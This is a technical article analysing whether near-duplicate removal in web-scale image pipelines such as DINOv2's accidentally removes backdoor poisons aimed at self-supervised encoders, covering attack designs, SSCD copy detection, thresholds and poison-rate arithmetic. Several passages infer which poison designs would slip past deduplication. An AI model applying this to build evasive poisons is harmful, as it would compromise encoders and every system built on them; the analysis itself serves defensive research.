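# Near-duplicate removal as an accidental filter against backdoor image poisons

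## Backdoor poisons and the reasons for removing duplicate images

People who build large image collections for machine learning routinely remove near-duplicates. They download hundreds of millions or even billions of pictures from the web, find those that are edited copies of one another, and keep one version of each to save computation and make the collection more varied. A backdoor poison is an image designed to make a network trained on it misbehave later. An attacker publishes it in the hope that a collector will download it. Poisons usually come in batches of several hundred that share some visual content, so near-duplicate removal might discard some of them by accident. Whether it does depends on the kind of repetition the poisons rely on.

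### Training an encoder without labels

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other systems use in place of the image. Images with similar content should get similar embeddings. Many current encoders learn from images alone, without captions or category labels. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) trained Meta's encoder of that name on 142 million images, most of them from the web. Its successor, *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), started from a pool of about 17 billion images in public Instagram posts, and both collections are too large for anyone to look through by hand.

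With no labels, the training signal has to come from the pictures themselves. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, gave a plain version of the method. The training software cuts two random crops from an image, resizes them, and randomly shifts their colours and blurs them. It then adjusts the network so that the two crops get similar embeddings and crops of other images get different ones. For two crops *i* and *j* of the same picture, in a batch of *N* pictures, the quantity to minimise is

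$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here *z* is a crop's embedding after it passes through a small extra network, which the developers discard after training. The function sim is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point the same way and equals 1 when their directions are identical. The constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is small when a crop is closer to its partner than to any other crop in the batch. In a batch of 4,096 pictures, each crop has one partner and 8,190 non-matches.

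DINOv2 and DINOv3 use a different loss, which trains a "student" network to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network on a different crop of the same image. They also add a second task based on hidden patches, but matching crops is still central. DINOv3 takes two large and eight small crops from every image.

One crop of a dog photograph may contain the head, and the other may contain the hind legs and some grass. To match them, the network has to treat heads, hind legs and, to some extent, grass as belonging together. So content that regularly appears in the same picture tends to have similar embeddings. This is useful for ordinary photographs, because things that appear together are usually related.

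A developer can turn an encoder into a classifier with little extra work. They freeze the encoder, run labelled images through it, and train a single linear layer to predict the labels from the embeddings. Chen and colleagues used this method to reach 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Siméoni and colleagues present DINOv3 as a single frozen encoder that can serve many tasks. A fault in such an encoder can reach every system built on it.

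### Backdoors, triggers and why crops matter

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, showed that poisoned images alone can put a backdoor into an encoder trained without labels. They chose a target class, the category an attacker wants triggered images to be mistaken for, such as Rottweilers. They pasted a small coloured square, the trigger, onto photographs of that class and mixed them into the training images. After training the encoder, they trained a linear classifier on it using only clean labelled images. The classifier was about as accurate on ordinary pictures as one built on a clean encoder, but it labelled many pictures of other things as Rottweilers when the square was pasted on.

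The attacker needs no access to the training process and only has to post images where a web crawler will find them. *DEFUSE* (2026), a paper on defences, still describes an attacker who slips images into the unlabelled collection, knowing only that the developer trains without labels.

There are two accounts of how the trigger becomes tied to the class, and they fit different poisons. Saha and colleagues suggest that the network easily learns the square because it looks nearly the same every time, and associates it with the target class because it appears only alongside that class. They also tested the other account, that the link forms when one crop contains the trigger and the other does not. It explains little for this kind of poison. When they put the trigger in only one of the two views, the classifier wrongly assigned an average of 52 triggered test images to the target class, compared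 with 461 in the normal attack and 23 with a clean encoder.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, built their poisons differently, by pasting a cut-out object from the target class and a trigger side by side onto an unrelated background, so that one crop would often contain the object and the other the trigger. Matching those two crops pulls the trigger's embedding towards the object's. Their best evidence for this is that when they forced the second crop to lie close to the first, the share of triggered images classified as the target class fell from 89.9% to 0.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 61.2% to 56.3%. Switching off random cropping also stopped the attack but halved the encoder's accuracy, so that result is harder to interpret.

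In both cases, the trigger and something from the target class must appear in the same image. Methods that do not match crops seem less vulnerable. Saha and colleagues found that the attack had almost no effect on two older training methods, one that solves jigsaw puzzles and one that predicts rotations, though both produced much weaker encoders. A method that reconstructs hidden patches was also less affected. DINOv2 combines crop matching with hidden patches, so results from purely crop-based encoders may not apply to it exactly.

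### How many poisons it takes

Two measures recur in this literature. The poison rate is the share of training images that are poisons. The attack success rate is the share of trigger-carrying test images that the classifier assigns to the target class.

In their main experiment, Saha and colleagues poisoned 650 images (0.5%) in a training set of roughly 130,000, which had about 1,300 images in each of 100 categories. They then pasted the trigger onto about 5,000 test images. With one common training method, the classifier misclassified 461 of these as the target class, averaged over ten choices of target. That is an attack success rate of about 9%, compared with roughly 0.5% for a clean encoder. With another training method, the average was 1,442 images, or about 29%. Zhang and colleagues reached 89.9% with the same number and rate of poisons, so the design of the poison also matters a great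 deal.

However, the attack's success depends on the number of poisons. When Saha and colleagues doubled the poison rate from 0.5% to 1%, the number of misclassified images rose from 461 to 1,683. At 0.05%, or about 65 poisons, it was almost the same as for a clean encoder. These figures suggest that a filter would have to remove around nine in ten of 650 poisons to make the attack fail. Removing half would weaken the attack but might well leave a working backdoor.

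It is less clear what this means for DINOv2's collection, which is about a thousand times larger. If the poisoning rate matters, an attacker would need 71,000 poisons (0.05% of 142 million images) and would have to produce them in bulk. If the absolute number matters more, a few hundred might be enough, a possibility that Saha and colleagues raised but did not test at that scale. Either way, the attacker has to repeat the association many times, and the easiest way to do that is to reuse the same material.

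### Why collectors remove duplicates

The web is full of repeated pictures. *GPIC* (Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues, 2026) traces the duplicates in its collection of about 100 million images to burst photography, reposts, and edited versions of memes and viral pictures. *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (Webster, Simon and colleagues, 2023) estimates that roughly 700 million of the two billion images in that public collection were duplicates.

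Training repeatedly on the same picture uses computation but improves the network little. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), the report on an image generator, gives training efficiency as one reason for a deduplication step that removed about 20% of the candidate images. NVIDIA's *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a similar step for video, which removed about 30% of the data. Duplicates also skew a collection, since a meme with ten thousand copies counts ten thousand times. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) lists this skew, overfitting and memorisation as reasons for removing duplicates.

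Memorisation is mostly a concern for networks that generate images, because they can reproduce a training picture outright. Webster and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion, a generator trained on LAION images, with the captions of some of the most heavily duplicated images in LAION-2B. Several of the outputs were verbatim copies, including one of a picture that occurred more than 5,000 times. Stable Diffusion did not reproduce other heavily duplicated pictures, so repetition only partly explains memorisation.

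Another reason to remove duplicates is that test images can leak into the training set, which makes a network look better than it is. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), a study of Vietnamese image search, reports that 401 of the 558 test images in one benchmark were near-duplicates of images in a training set the researchers were using. *FineVision* (2025) describes checking training images against 66 public benchmarks to find such leaks.

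None of these works gives catching attackers as a reason for removing duplicates. Oquab and colleagues say that the step reduces redundancy, increases diversity and allows a proper evaluation of the encoder. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, warn that pipelines like DINOv2's are open to poisoned images from unvetted sources. But they too describe deduplication in that pipeline as a way to increase diversity and filter out overlap with test sets, not as a defence. They propose a separate detector for poisoned images.

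Deduplication still resembles defences against poisoning in some ways. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that poisoning often means adding many samples with a common feature, and that defences often remove examples because of how they relate to other examples. Deduplication also removes images on this basis, but it considers only a narrow relation, whether they are near-duplicates.

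### Copies, edited copies and pictures of the same thing

*The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Douze, Tolias and colleagues, 2021) arranges the meanings of "duplicate" as nested levels. Suppose someone posts a photograph of a Rottweiler on a beach. A second upload of the identical file is an exact duplicate, which software can find by comparing the files bit by bit. A recompressed version is a near-exact duplicate, and most people would not see the difference. A version that has been cropped and captioned is an edited copy. Another photograph of the same dog, taken from a different angle, shows the same instance, and a photograph of some other Rottweiler shows only the same category.

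For poisons, a near-duplicate is an image that comes from the same source picture as another, after edits such as cropping or recompression. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Roy and colleagues, 2022) adopted this definition for SSCD, the copy detector used in DINOv2's pipeline. Burst photos are a borderline case because two frames can look almost identical although each is a separate photograph, and dataset collectors differ on how to treat them.

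People who build image datasets want to keep different pictures of similar things, because a dataset with only one picture of each subject, such as a Rottweiler, would be useless. Aubin and colleagues remove crops, flips and watermarked versions but keep images that are related in meaning but visually distinct. Chandrasegaran and colleagues also chose a cautious rule to avoid discarding distinct pictures. *IronViT* (2026), a recent encoder project, describes a first pass meant to remove only near-identical variants and leaves pictures with similar meaning to a separate step.

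Copy detection was developed to counter adversaries other than poisoners. Social media platforms use it to recognise banned pictures when people upload them again, and Douze and colleagues note that users alter a blocked image slightly and retry. Those users are trying to get one known picture past a filter, whereas a poisoner doesn't need any particular picture and can start from hundreds of different ones.

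### Which repetition gets removed

Poisons need repetition to teach a model an association. Deduplication removes repetition only when whole images look like versions of one source, such as when an attacker uploads the same poisoned photograph 650 times with small edits, which a careful attacker has no reason to do.

Two other kinds of repeated content are harder to judge. One is a shared trigger, where the same small square appears on hundreds of different photographs. The rest of each image differs, so the poisons have little in common as whole pictures. The other is a reused object. Zhang and colleagues made their 650 poisons from three cut-out objects, so each object appeared in more than 200 images on average. A cut-out covers much more of the picture than a trigger does, and two poisons with the same object share a copied piece of one source photograph, even though their backgrounds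 are unrelated.

No published study appears to have run known poisons of either kind through a deduplication pipeline and counted how many remained. There are good measurements of the attacks and, separately, of how copy detectors score different kinds of edits. The effect of deduplication on poisons has to be inferred from these measurements, starting with how a pipeline decides that two images match.

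## How pipelines find and remove near-duplicates

Oquab and colleagues removed duplicates from DINOv2's web images in several passes. They used hashes to discard near-identical copies, then used a copy detector to sort the remaining images into duplicate groups and kept one image from each. Next, they deleted images that were too similar to any in their benchmarks, and chose the training images from what remained. One pass could miss a batch of poisoned images that another would remove.

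### Hashes for near-exact copies

The raw images came from a public repository of crawled web pages. Oquab and colleagues extracted the image links from each page, dropped links to unsafe or restricted domains, and downloaded the rest. They then filtered out images that were not safe for work, blurred identifiable faces and removed duplicates with a "PCA hash", which they do not describe further. The main text of their paper gives 1.2 billion remaining images, but the appendix gives 1.3 billion. The appendix figure is the better one for tracking images through the pipeline because only the appendix has counts for the later steps.

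An image hash is a short code that stays the same, or nearly the same, when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. Aubin and colleagues describe pHash, an image hash they used to build MONET, a collection of about 104 million images for training image generators. The software shrinks a picture to 32 by 32 grey pixels and measures 64 broad patterns of light and dark in it. For each pattern, it records one bit that shows whether the value is above or below the median. It then compares two pictures by counting the bits that differ.

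This takes little computation, but it only works for light edits. Aubin and colleagues found that pHash tolerates recompression, resizing and small overlays, but that a flip, a crop or a change of colour can make two copies look unrelated. Accepting looser matches can also pair unrelated pictures. pHash gave almost the same code to pictures of a bee, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, because each showed a small object on a plain background.

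A perceptual hash should catch repeated uploads of the same poison. Since it tolerates small overlays, it might also match a photograph with a small trigger to the clean original. It would rarely match poisons made from different photographs, because their broad patterns of light and dark would differ.

### Duplicate groups

To find the copies that hashes miss, Oquab and colleagues computed an SSCD embedding for every image. SSCD is trained to place edited copies of a picture close together. They compared two images *s* and *r* using cosine similarity,

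$$m(s,r) = \frac{f(s) \cdot f(r)}{\|f(s)\|_2 \, \|f(r)\|_2}$$

where *f* is the SSCD network.

Oquab and colleagues looked up only the 64 nearest neighbours of each of their 1.3 billion images, which left about 83 billion pairs to check, out of more than 800 million billion possible pairs. They used Faiss, a search library that divides the embeddings into regions and compares compressed versions of them. This makes the search fast, but it can miss some neighbours. The whole process, including the later choice of training images, took less than two days on 160 graphics processors.

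The software linked an image to a neighbour if their similarity was above the match threshold of 0.6. It then put all images joined by a chain of links into one duplicate group, known as a connected component. Oquab and colleagues kept one image from each group, which reduced the pool from 1.3 billion to 1.1 billion images, or by about 15%. This step is self-deduplication, because it compares the pool only with itself.

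The limit of 64 neighbours saves few copies from removal when someone uploads many copies of one poison. Suppose 650 copies all match one another and the search works correctly. Each copy links to 64 others, so every group has at least 65 members and there are at most ten groups. Keeping one copy per group removes at least 640. Aubin and colleagues also looked up 64 neighbours per image, and report that this was enough to cover the largest group they saw.

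Under a keep-one rule, the number of surviving poisons depends on how many groups they form, not how many the attacker uploads. If 650 poisons fall into 65 groups of ten, at most 65 survive, which is roughly the number at which Saha and colleagues found their attack stopped working. If no poison matches any other image, all 650 survive.

Oquab and colleagues do not say how they chose which image to keep for DINOv2, so it is unclear whether a poison or the clean photograph it came from would remain when a group contains both. The choice doesn't matter much when a group contains only poisons, since one of them will survive anyway. Aubin and colleagues kept the image with the best resolution and broke ties with a score for visual appeal.

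### Chaining

Grouping by connected components can put two images that do not match each other in the same group. For example, someone might cut a wide photograph of a beach into four overlapping pieces, A, B, C and D, from left to right. The similarities below are made up for illustration.

| Pair | Similarity | Linked at 0.6? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.65 | Yes |
| B and C | 0.65 | Yes |
| C and D | 0.65 | Yes |
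| A and C | 0.30 | No |
| B and D | 0.30 | No |
| A and D | 0.10 | No |

A and D have no part of the beach in common, and their similarity is far below the threshold. But A links to B, B to C, and C to D, so all four are in one group and the software keeps only one. If it instead removed only direct matches of an image it had already kept, it could keep A and C and remove B and D.

Some methods fall between these two. Webster and colleagues went through LAION-2B one image at a time and passed each image's group label on to any matches later in the list. Unlike with connected components, the resulting groups depend on the order of the images. The order A, B, C, D puts all four images in one group, while the order A, C, B, D leaves A alone and groups the other three.

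Chaining makes a larger batch of poisons easier to catch. Two poisons may be too different to match directly, but a series of matches through other poisons in the batch or through clean images can connect them.

*LOH and behold* (2016), a paper on searching large photo collections, used connected components to group 100 million photographs. Many groups of 100 to 10,000 images showed the same kind of thing, such as motorbikes in the air or British telephone booths, rather than copies of one picture. The method predates SSCD and did not use a specialised copy detector, so loose matching may explain these groups as much as chaining does.

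More recently, *Institutional Books* (2026) used SSCD to search for duplicates among 43.7 million pictures cut from digitised books. Before further filtering, the largest group contained 824,599 similar decorative items and the second largest contained 418,436 barcodes. It isn't clear how much of the barcode group came from chaining and how much from direct matches between similar-looking barcodes. Either way, keeping one image per group would have left only one of those barcodes. The team instead removed images only when the SSCD groups and the hash groups agreed, which still cut the collection by 19.6%.

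Chandrasegaran and colleagues limited chaining in another way when they built GPIC. They linked images only if their SSCD similarity was above 0.90, after checking pairs by eye to see what different scores meant. For any pair above 0.9625, they removed the image with the lower resolution. For weaker links, they removed images only from groups of at least five, keeping the one with the highest resolution. Three images with similarities of 0.92 would all stay, but 300 would be reduced to one. This rule removes most of a large batch of poisons, but only if they are similar enough to pass 0.90.

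### Deleting everything close to a benchmark

Oquab and colleagues then compared the remaining 1.1 billion images with the benchmarks they planned to use for testing, a step called relative deduplication. They looked for the duplicate group that each benchmark image belonged to, this time with a match threshold of 0.45, and deleted every pool image in that group, which left 744 million images. They describe 0.45 as "stricter" than 0.6, meaning that the lower threshold counts more pairs as matches, so fewer images get through.

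Suppose each image in another chain of four has a similarity of 0.5 with the next. Self-deduplication keeps all four, because 0.5 is below 0.6. But if the last image also has a similarity of 0.5 with a benchmark photograph, relative deduplication deletes all four, including the first, which may look nothing like the benchmark.

So relative deduplication does not apply a lower threshold to the whole pool. If 650 poisons match one another at 0.5, neither step removes them unless at least one connects to a benchmark image, in which case relative deduplication could remove all 650.

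This step deleted 356 million images, or about a third of the pool, compared with 200 million for self-deduplication. Chaining at a low threshold probably explains why a check against leaked test images removed so many. Aubin and colleagues measured how similar each image in their own deduplicated pool was to its nearest neighbour. Most scores were below about 0.5, and those pairs were different pictures. A threshold of 0.45 would link many of them, and chains of such links could connect a benchmark image to many unrelated photographs. Oquab and colleagues do not give the sizes of the groups they deleted, so this is an inference.

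Other teams have handled overlap with benchmarks more cautiously. The *FineVision* team scored each training image by its highest similarity to any benchmark image, which involves no chaining. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions for Visually Grounded Understanding* (2026), a paper on matching images with long captions, checked the matches by hand. Using a different copy detector and a threshold of about 0.604, it found 1,195 candidate pairs but confirmed only 15 overlapping images among 25,417 benchmark images. Scores from different detectors are not directly comparable, but the result shows that many flagged pairs can be false matches. Oquab and colleagues do not mention a manual check.

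The paper is also unclear about which benchmark images the pipeline used. According to the main text, the pipeline removed near-duplicates of images in the test or validation sets. According to the appendix, it compared the pool with the train and test splits. These descriptions can't both be complete. The appendix version makes sense as a way to reduce redundancy, since the final collection already includes several public datasets in full.

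The difference could matter to an attacker, because ImageNet's main training set, with about 1.28 million photographs sorted by category, is a convenient source of base photographs. If the appendix is right, deduplication would remove a poison made from one of them as long as it still resembled the original closely enough, but if the main text is right, the poison would be at risk only if it happened to connect to a test or validation image.

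### Later pipelines

Pipelines from 2025 and 2026 share many parts but differ in how similar two images must be to count as copies. The table compares the steps for which developers published a removal rate.

| Step | Match threshold | What the developers did with matches | Images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, self-deduplication | 0.6 | Kept one per group | 15% |
| DINOv2, relative deduplication | 0.45 | Deleted every group containing a benchmark image | 32% |
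| MONET, SSCD step | 0.75 | Kept one per group | 4.5% |
| HiDream-O1-Image | Not stated | Kept one | About 20% |

For MONET, Aubin and colleagues report a cumulative reduction of 8.0% after deduplication. This figure includes images they removed for safety reasons and excludes 19.7 million duplicates already found within individual sources by comparing hashes and web addresses. The SSCD step alone removed 5.22 million of roughly 117 million images, or the 4.5% shown in the table. Most of MONET's duplicates were therefore simple copies that could be found without a copy detector.

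Aubin and colleagues use the threshold of 0.75 that SSCD's developers recommend, and they checked it by inspecting pairs at different levels of similarity. They concluded that pairs above it were consistently near-duplicates, though they report some false matches between images made from the same template. Two poisons with a similarity of 0.7 would both stay in MONET, while DINOv2's pipeline would probably group them. The comparison is inexact because Oquab and colleagues do not name the version of SSCD they used.

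*HiDream-O1-Image* reduces the computation needed to search for near-duplicates by dividing the images into 16,000 clusters, computed from a sample of 2 million, and comparing images only within each cluster. Two close copies usually land in the same cluster because their embeddings are almost the same. Less similar images are more likely to land in different clusters and so never be compared, which probably helps poisons that share only part of their content evade removal. The paper does not report whether matches were chained together, so the effect on a large batch is hard to predict.

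In *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) followed DINOv2's general approach to train an encoder named LingBot-Vision. They started with about 2 billion web images and ended with a collection of 161 million, of which about 143 million came from the web pool. Their description of the data preparation mentions deduplication but gives no method or threshold. It also mentions retrieval before deduplication, the reverse of DINOv2's order. Retrieval means searching the pool for images similar to those in chosen public datasets. The same web image can turn up in several searches, so "deduplication" might mean only removing these repeated results. An encoder trained with DINOv2's general approach therefore may not have the same protection against repeated poisons.

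In a similar case, Siméoni and colleagues describe DINOv3's data preparation in some detail but mention neither copy detection nor duplicate removal. They built one part of the training set by sorting 17 billion Instagram images into clusters at five levels, from 200 million small clusters up to 25,000 large ones, and drawing a balanced sample of 1.689 billion images. They built another part by retrieval, using a procedure "similar to" DINOv2's, and added several public datasets.

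The DINOv3 team may have removed duplicates without reporting it, or borrowed that step from DINOv2 along with the retrieval procedure. But nothing in their description supports assuming that DINOv3's images went through DINOv2's copy detector. Balanced sampling might have thinned out repeated images anyway, since copies of a popular meme would fall into the same few clusters. However, it selects about one image in ten whether or not an image has duplicates, and it doesn't ensure that exactly one copy is kept.

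### The share of poisons after deduplication

Removing duplicates can also help an attacker. If clean images disappear and poisons do not, the poisons make up a larger share of what remains. As long as poisons are rare, the effect is approximately

$$\text{new poison rate} \approx \text{old poison rate} \times \frac{s}{r}$$

where *s* is the fraction of poisons that survive and *r* is the fraction of all images that survive.

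In DINOv2's pipeline, *r* is 1.1/1.3, or about 0.85, after self-deduplication. If every poison survives, the poison rate rises to 1.18 times its starting value. After relative deduplication, *r* falls to 0.744/1.3, or about 0.57, and the poison rate reaches 1.75 times its starting value. For example, 650,000 poisons would make up 0.05% of the original 1.3 billion images, 0.059% after the first step and 0.087% after the second. If the pool started with 1.2 billion images, the figure given in the paper's main text, the factors are 1.09 and 1.61.

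The same formula implies that self-deduplication lowers the poison rate only if it removes more than about 15% of the poisons. The two steps together must remove more than about 43%. If they removed only a third, fewer poisons would remain, but the poison rate would rise.

It is still unknown whether the number of poisoned images or their rate matters more, because Saha and colleagues varied the two together. Removing clean duplicates gives the attacker no advantage if the number matters, but if the rate does, raising it by a factor of 1.75 could be significant for an attack near the point where it begins to work.

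The poison rate changes again when the developers choose their training images. From the 744 million images that remained, Oquab and colleagues retrieved those that resembled pictures in the public datasets they had selected. For each image in ImageNet's main training set, for instance, they took the 32 nearest matches. About 125 million of the 142 million images in the final collection were retrieved, so at most one in six of the 744 million made it in.

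If retrieval selected poisons at the same rate as other web images, the 650,000 poisons in the example would shrink to about 109,000, or 0.077% of the final collection. But retrieval might select poisons at a higher rate, because a poison made from a photograph of a Rottweiler still looks like a Rottweiler, and ImageNet contains many pictures of dogs. In the extreme case, all 650,000 would be selected and make up 0.46% of the collection, about nine times their original share and close to the 0.5% that Saha and colleagues used in their main experiment.

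## What a copy-detection embedding counts as a copy

A pipeline that uses SSCD treats two images as duplicates when the similarity score of their embeddings is above a threshold, so how many poisons in a batch it removes depends on what raises that score. Pizzi and colleagues count two images as copies only if they come from the same two-dimensional source image. This definition doesn't specify how much of each image must come from that source, so it is unclear whether poisons that share only a trigger or a cut-out object count as copies. How SSCD scores such pairs depends on how it was trained.

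### Same picture or same subject

Most encoders give similar embeddings to pictures of similar things. This helps with classification, because a linear classifier can easily pick out Rottweilers if their embeddings form a dense cluster with empty space around it. Copy detection needs each photograph's embedding to be close only to those of its own edited copies, and far from those of all other photographs, including other photographs of Rottweilers.

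Training an encoder to detect copies conflicts to some extent with training it to classify images. When Pizzi and colleagues gradually strengthened a term that spreads embeddings apart in the contrastive method of Chen and colleagues, copy detection improved but classification accuracy on ImageNet fell. Encoders built for general use are also poor copy detectors. *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (Lu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compares several encoders on a benchmark of edited copies, with each encoder's threshold set so that nine in ten matches were correct. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, found 6.8% of the copies, and SSCD found 38.3%.

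So several hundred poisons should not match merely because they all show Rottweilers. But Pizzi and colleagues warn that SSCD may identify different photographs of one scene, such as a landmark, as copies. *Relational Self-supervised Distillation with Compact Descriptors for Image Copy Detection* (Kim, Woo and Nang, 2024) describes such look-alikes as one of the two main difficulties in copy detection, and gives the example of one place photographed at different times. If the base photographs for a batch of poisons were all taken at one tourist spot, some poisons might match for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

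### The two training losses

SSCD's training starts from the contrastive loss of Chen and colleagues, which pulls two edited versions of a picture together and pushes other images away. The main change is that some of SSCD's edits blend two pictures, so an image can have several matches. Let $U_i$ be the set of images in the batch that have no source picture in common with image *i*, and let $s_{i,j}$ be the cosine similarity of images *i* and *j* divided by the constant τ. The loss for one matching pair is

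$$\text{loss}(i,j) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \in U_i} e^{\,s_{i,k} - s_{i,j}}\Big)$$

The sum covers only images that do not match *i*, so the embedding of an image made from two pictures can move towards both without a penalty. The software averages this loss over each image's matches and then over the batch. Pizzi and colleagues set τ to 0.05, half the value in the original method, which makes the loss more sensitive to small differences in similarity.

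The contrastive loss becomes small once copies are clearly closer than everything else, and at that point two look-alike photographs may still be fairly close together. An entropy term deals with them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log d_i, \qquad d_i = \min_{k \in U_i} \lVert z_i - z_k \rVert$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance from embedding $z_i$ to the nearest non-copy in the batch, and the term penalises it for being short. Because of the logarithm, the push is ten times as strong at a distance of 0.1 as at a distance of 1. It therefore acts mainly on pairs that crowd each other, and the embeddings end up spread fairly evenly over the available space. The total loss is

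$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}}$$

Pizzi and colleagues chose a weight of λ = 30 for the entropy term. Adding the term raised the network's copy-detection score from 33.0 to 50.4 out of 100, more than any other single change they made. Above λ = 40, training became unstable and tended to produce embeddings that were evenly spread but meaningless, with copies no longer close together.

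The even spread matters because a deduplication pipeline applies one threshold to every pair. Without that spread, two unusual pictures with a similarity of 0.6 might be copies, while two beach photographs with the same similarity might only show similar scenes.

### From an image to 512 numbers

To embed an image, the software resizes it so that its shorter side is 288 pixels and passes it through a ResNet-50, a widely used image network. The network outputs a coarse grid with 2,048 feature values at each position. Each feature responds to some visual pattern, and the grid records roughly where the pattern appears.

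The next step, pooling, reduces each feature to one number for the whole image. The simplest way is to average over the grid. SSCD uses a generalised mean instead:

$$g_c = \left(\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{u \in \Omega} x_{c,u}^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $x_{c,u}$ is the strength of feature *c* at position *u*, and Ω is the set of all positions. Setting *p* to 1 gives the ordinary average, and a very large *p* gives the maximum. SSCD uses *p* = 3. If a feature is strong in a tenth of the grid and absent elsewhere, averaging reduces it to 10% of its peak, while SSCD's pooling reduces it to 46%. A small but distinctive patch can therefore affect the embedding more than its area suggests, unless the network has learned to ignore such patches.

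Pooling discards most of the information about where each pattern appeared. A linear layer then compresses the 2,048 numbers to 512, and the software scales the result to length 1. A pipeline that compares these embeddings has only 512 numbers per image and cannot check whether a particular patch of one image appears in another.

### Edits the network learns to ignore

SSCD learns which changes to ignore from the edits applied to its training images. These include the random crops, flips, colour changes and mild blur that Chen and colleagues used. Pizzi and colleagues added other edits for the version they recommend by default.

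| Added edit | Chance of applying it to an image |
|---|---|
| Strong blur | 50% |
| Emoji of random size | 20% |
| JPEG compression of random quality | 20% |
| Text in a random font, size, colour and opacity | 10% |
| Rotation | 10% |
| Mixup (blending two pictures) | 2.5% |
| CutMix (pasting part of one picture into another) | 2.5% |

A batch contains two versions of each of 4,096 pictures, and about 1,600 of these 8,192 images carry an emoji. The network has to match each emoji image with the other version of the same picture, which usually has no emoji, and separate it from nearly all the other emoji images, because they come from different pictures. An emoji therefore doesn't help identify which images match, and the network learns to give it little weight.

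The same reasoning applies to text. Pizzi and colleagues found that SSCD is somewhat insensitive to text even when the edits used in training don't include text, so it is unreliable for images that contain only text.

A batch of poisons with one small trigger on many different photographs closely resembles the emoji case. SSCD is trained to separate different photographs even when both carry an overlay, so a shared trigger should do little to make them match. This is an inference, because the training edits do not include coloured squares, and emoji, unlike the trigger, vary from image to image. The same training should make a poison match the clean photograph it was made from.

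### Training on partial copies

Mixup averages two pictures pixel by pixel, like a double exposure, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another. Pizzi and colleagues included both to imitate partial copies, where part of a picture appears in a composite, and trained the model to match each composite to both of its sources.

Pizzi and colleagues set how much each source contributes with a random number between 0 and 1, drawn from a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2, which favours even mixtures. About 69% of draws give each source at least a quarter of the mixture, and fewer than 6% give either source less than a tenth. SSCD's training data therefore included many composites that shared a large region with another image and few that shared only a small one.

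The network may have learned less from this than it seems. Only about one training image in twenty was a mixture, and adding mixtures raised the copy-detection score only from 60.4 to 61.5. Most partial matches in training paired a composite with an ordinary version of one of its sources. Two poisons that contain the same cut-out object are both composites, and such pairs would have been much rarer in training.

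### Tests on heavily edited copies

These scores come from DISC2021, Douze and colleagues' benchmark. It has 1 million reference images, 1 million training images, and two sets of 50,000 query images. In each query set, 10,000 images are edited copies of reference images and 40,000 have no match. Software made about 60% of the copies, usually by applying several edits, and people made the rest in a photo editor. The edits include crops, filters, simulated screenshots of a social media app, and pasting the picture onto an unrelated background. Douze and colleagues deliberately made the edits harder to detect than those people usually make online.

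A copy detector returns pairs of images with a score for each. The benchmark ranks the pairs from all queries in one list and calculates the micro average precision,

$$\mu\text{AP} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i)\,\Delta r(i)$$

where *p(i)* is the share of the first *i* pairs that are correct and Δ*r(i)* is the increase in the share of copies found when pair *i* joins the list. A detector scores 100, as a percentage, if it finds every copy and ranks all of them above every false match. Ranking the queries together tests whether one threshold works for all of them, which is also how deduplication uses the scores.

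SSCD scored 61.5, compared with 13.1 for a network trained with Chen and colleagues' original method. SSCD's score rose to 72.5 when Pizzi and colleagues adjusted each similarity for how close the query was to unrelated images. DINOv2's and MONET's pipelines compare plain cosine similarities, so 61.5 is a better guide to them than 72.5.

DISC2021 was also the basis of a competition with more than 200 participants. Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues (2022), in *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge*, estimated how much each kind of edit reduced the leading systems' accuracy. Edits that placed the source picture on top of an unrelated one were generally the hardest, especially for systems with a single embedding per image.

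Some systems did much better by comparing images region by region. The winner of the unrestricted track found the source about 80% of the time even when the source covered less than a fifth of the image. But it searched for pasted regions, embedded them separately and combined up to 33 networks. Its data for 1 million reference images took up about 900 gigabytes, compared with about 1 gigabyte for the single-embedding systems. At that rate, DINOv2's 1.3 billion images would need more than a petabyte.

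A single embedding can sometimes find a small pasted picture. *Contrastive Learning with Large Memory Bank and Negative Embedding Subtraction* (Yokoo, 2021) shows one example, found by the system that won the prize for single-embedding entries. One example is not enough to estimate a success rate, and the system trained on pasted pictures much more intensively than SSCD did. In the competition's final round, it found 55% of all copies at a threshold where 90% of its matches were correct.

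### What thresholds of 0.75 and 0.6 mean

The 0.75 threshold comes from *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection (SSCD)*, the guide published with SSCD's code. The guide states that, for the default version, DISC2021 pairs with a similarity above 0.75 are copies with 90% precision, meaning that nine in ten of these matches are correct. The 38.3% that Lu and colleagues report for SSCD is the share of all copies found at 90% precision, so a threshold of 0.75 probably misses about six in ten of the benchmark's copies.

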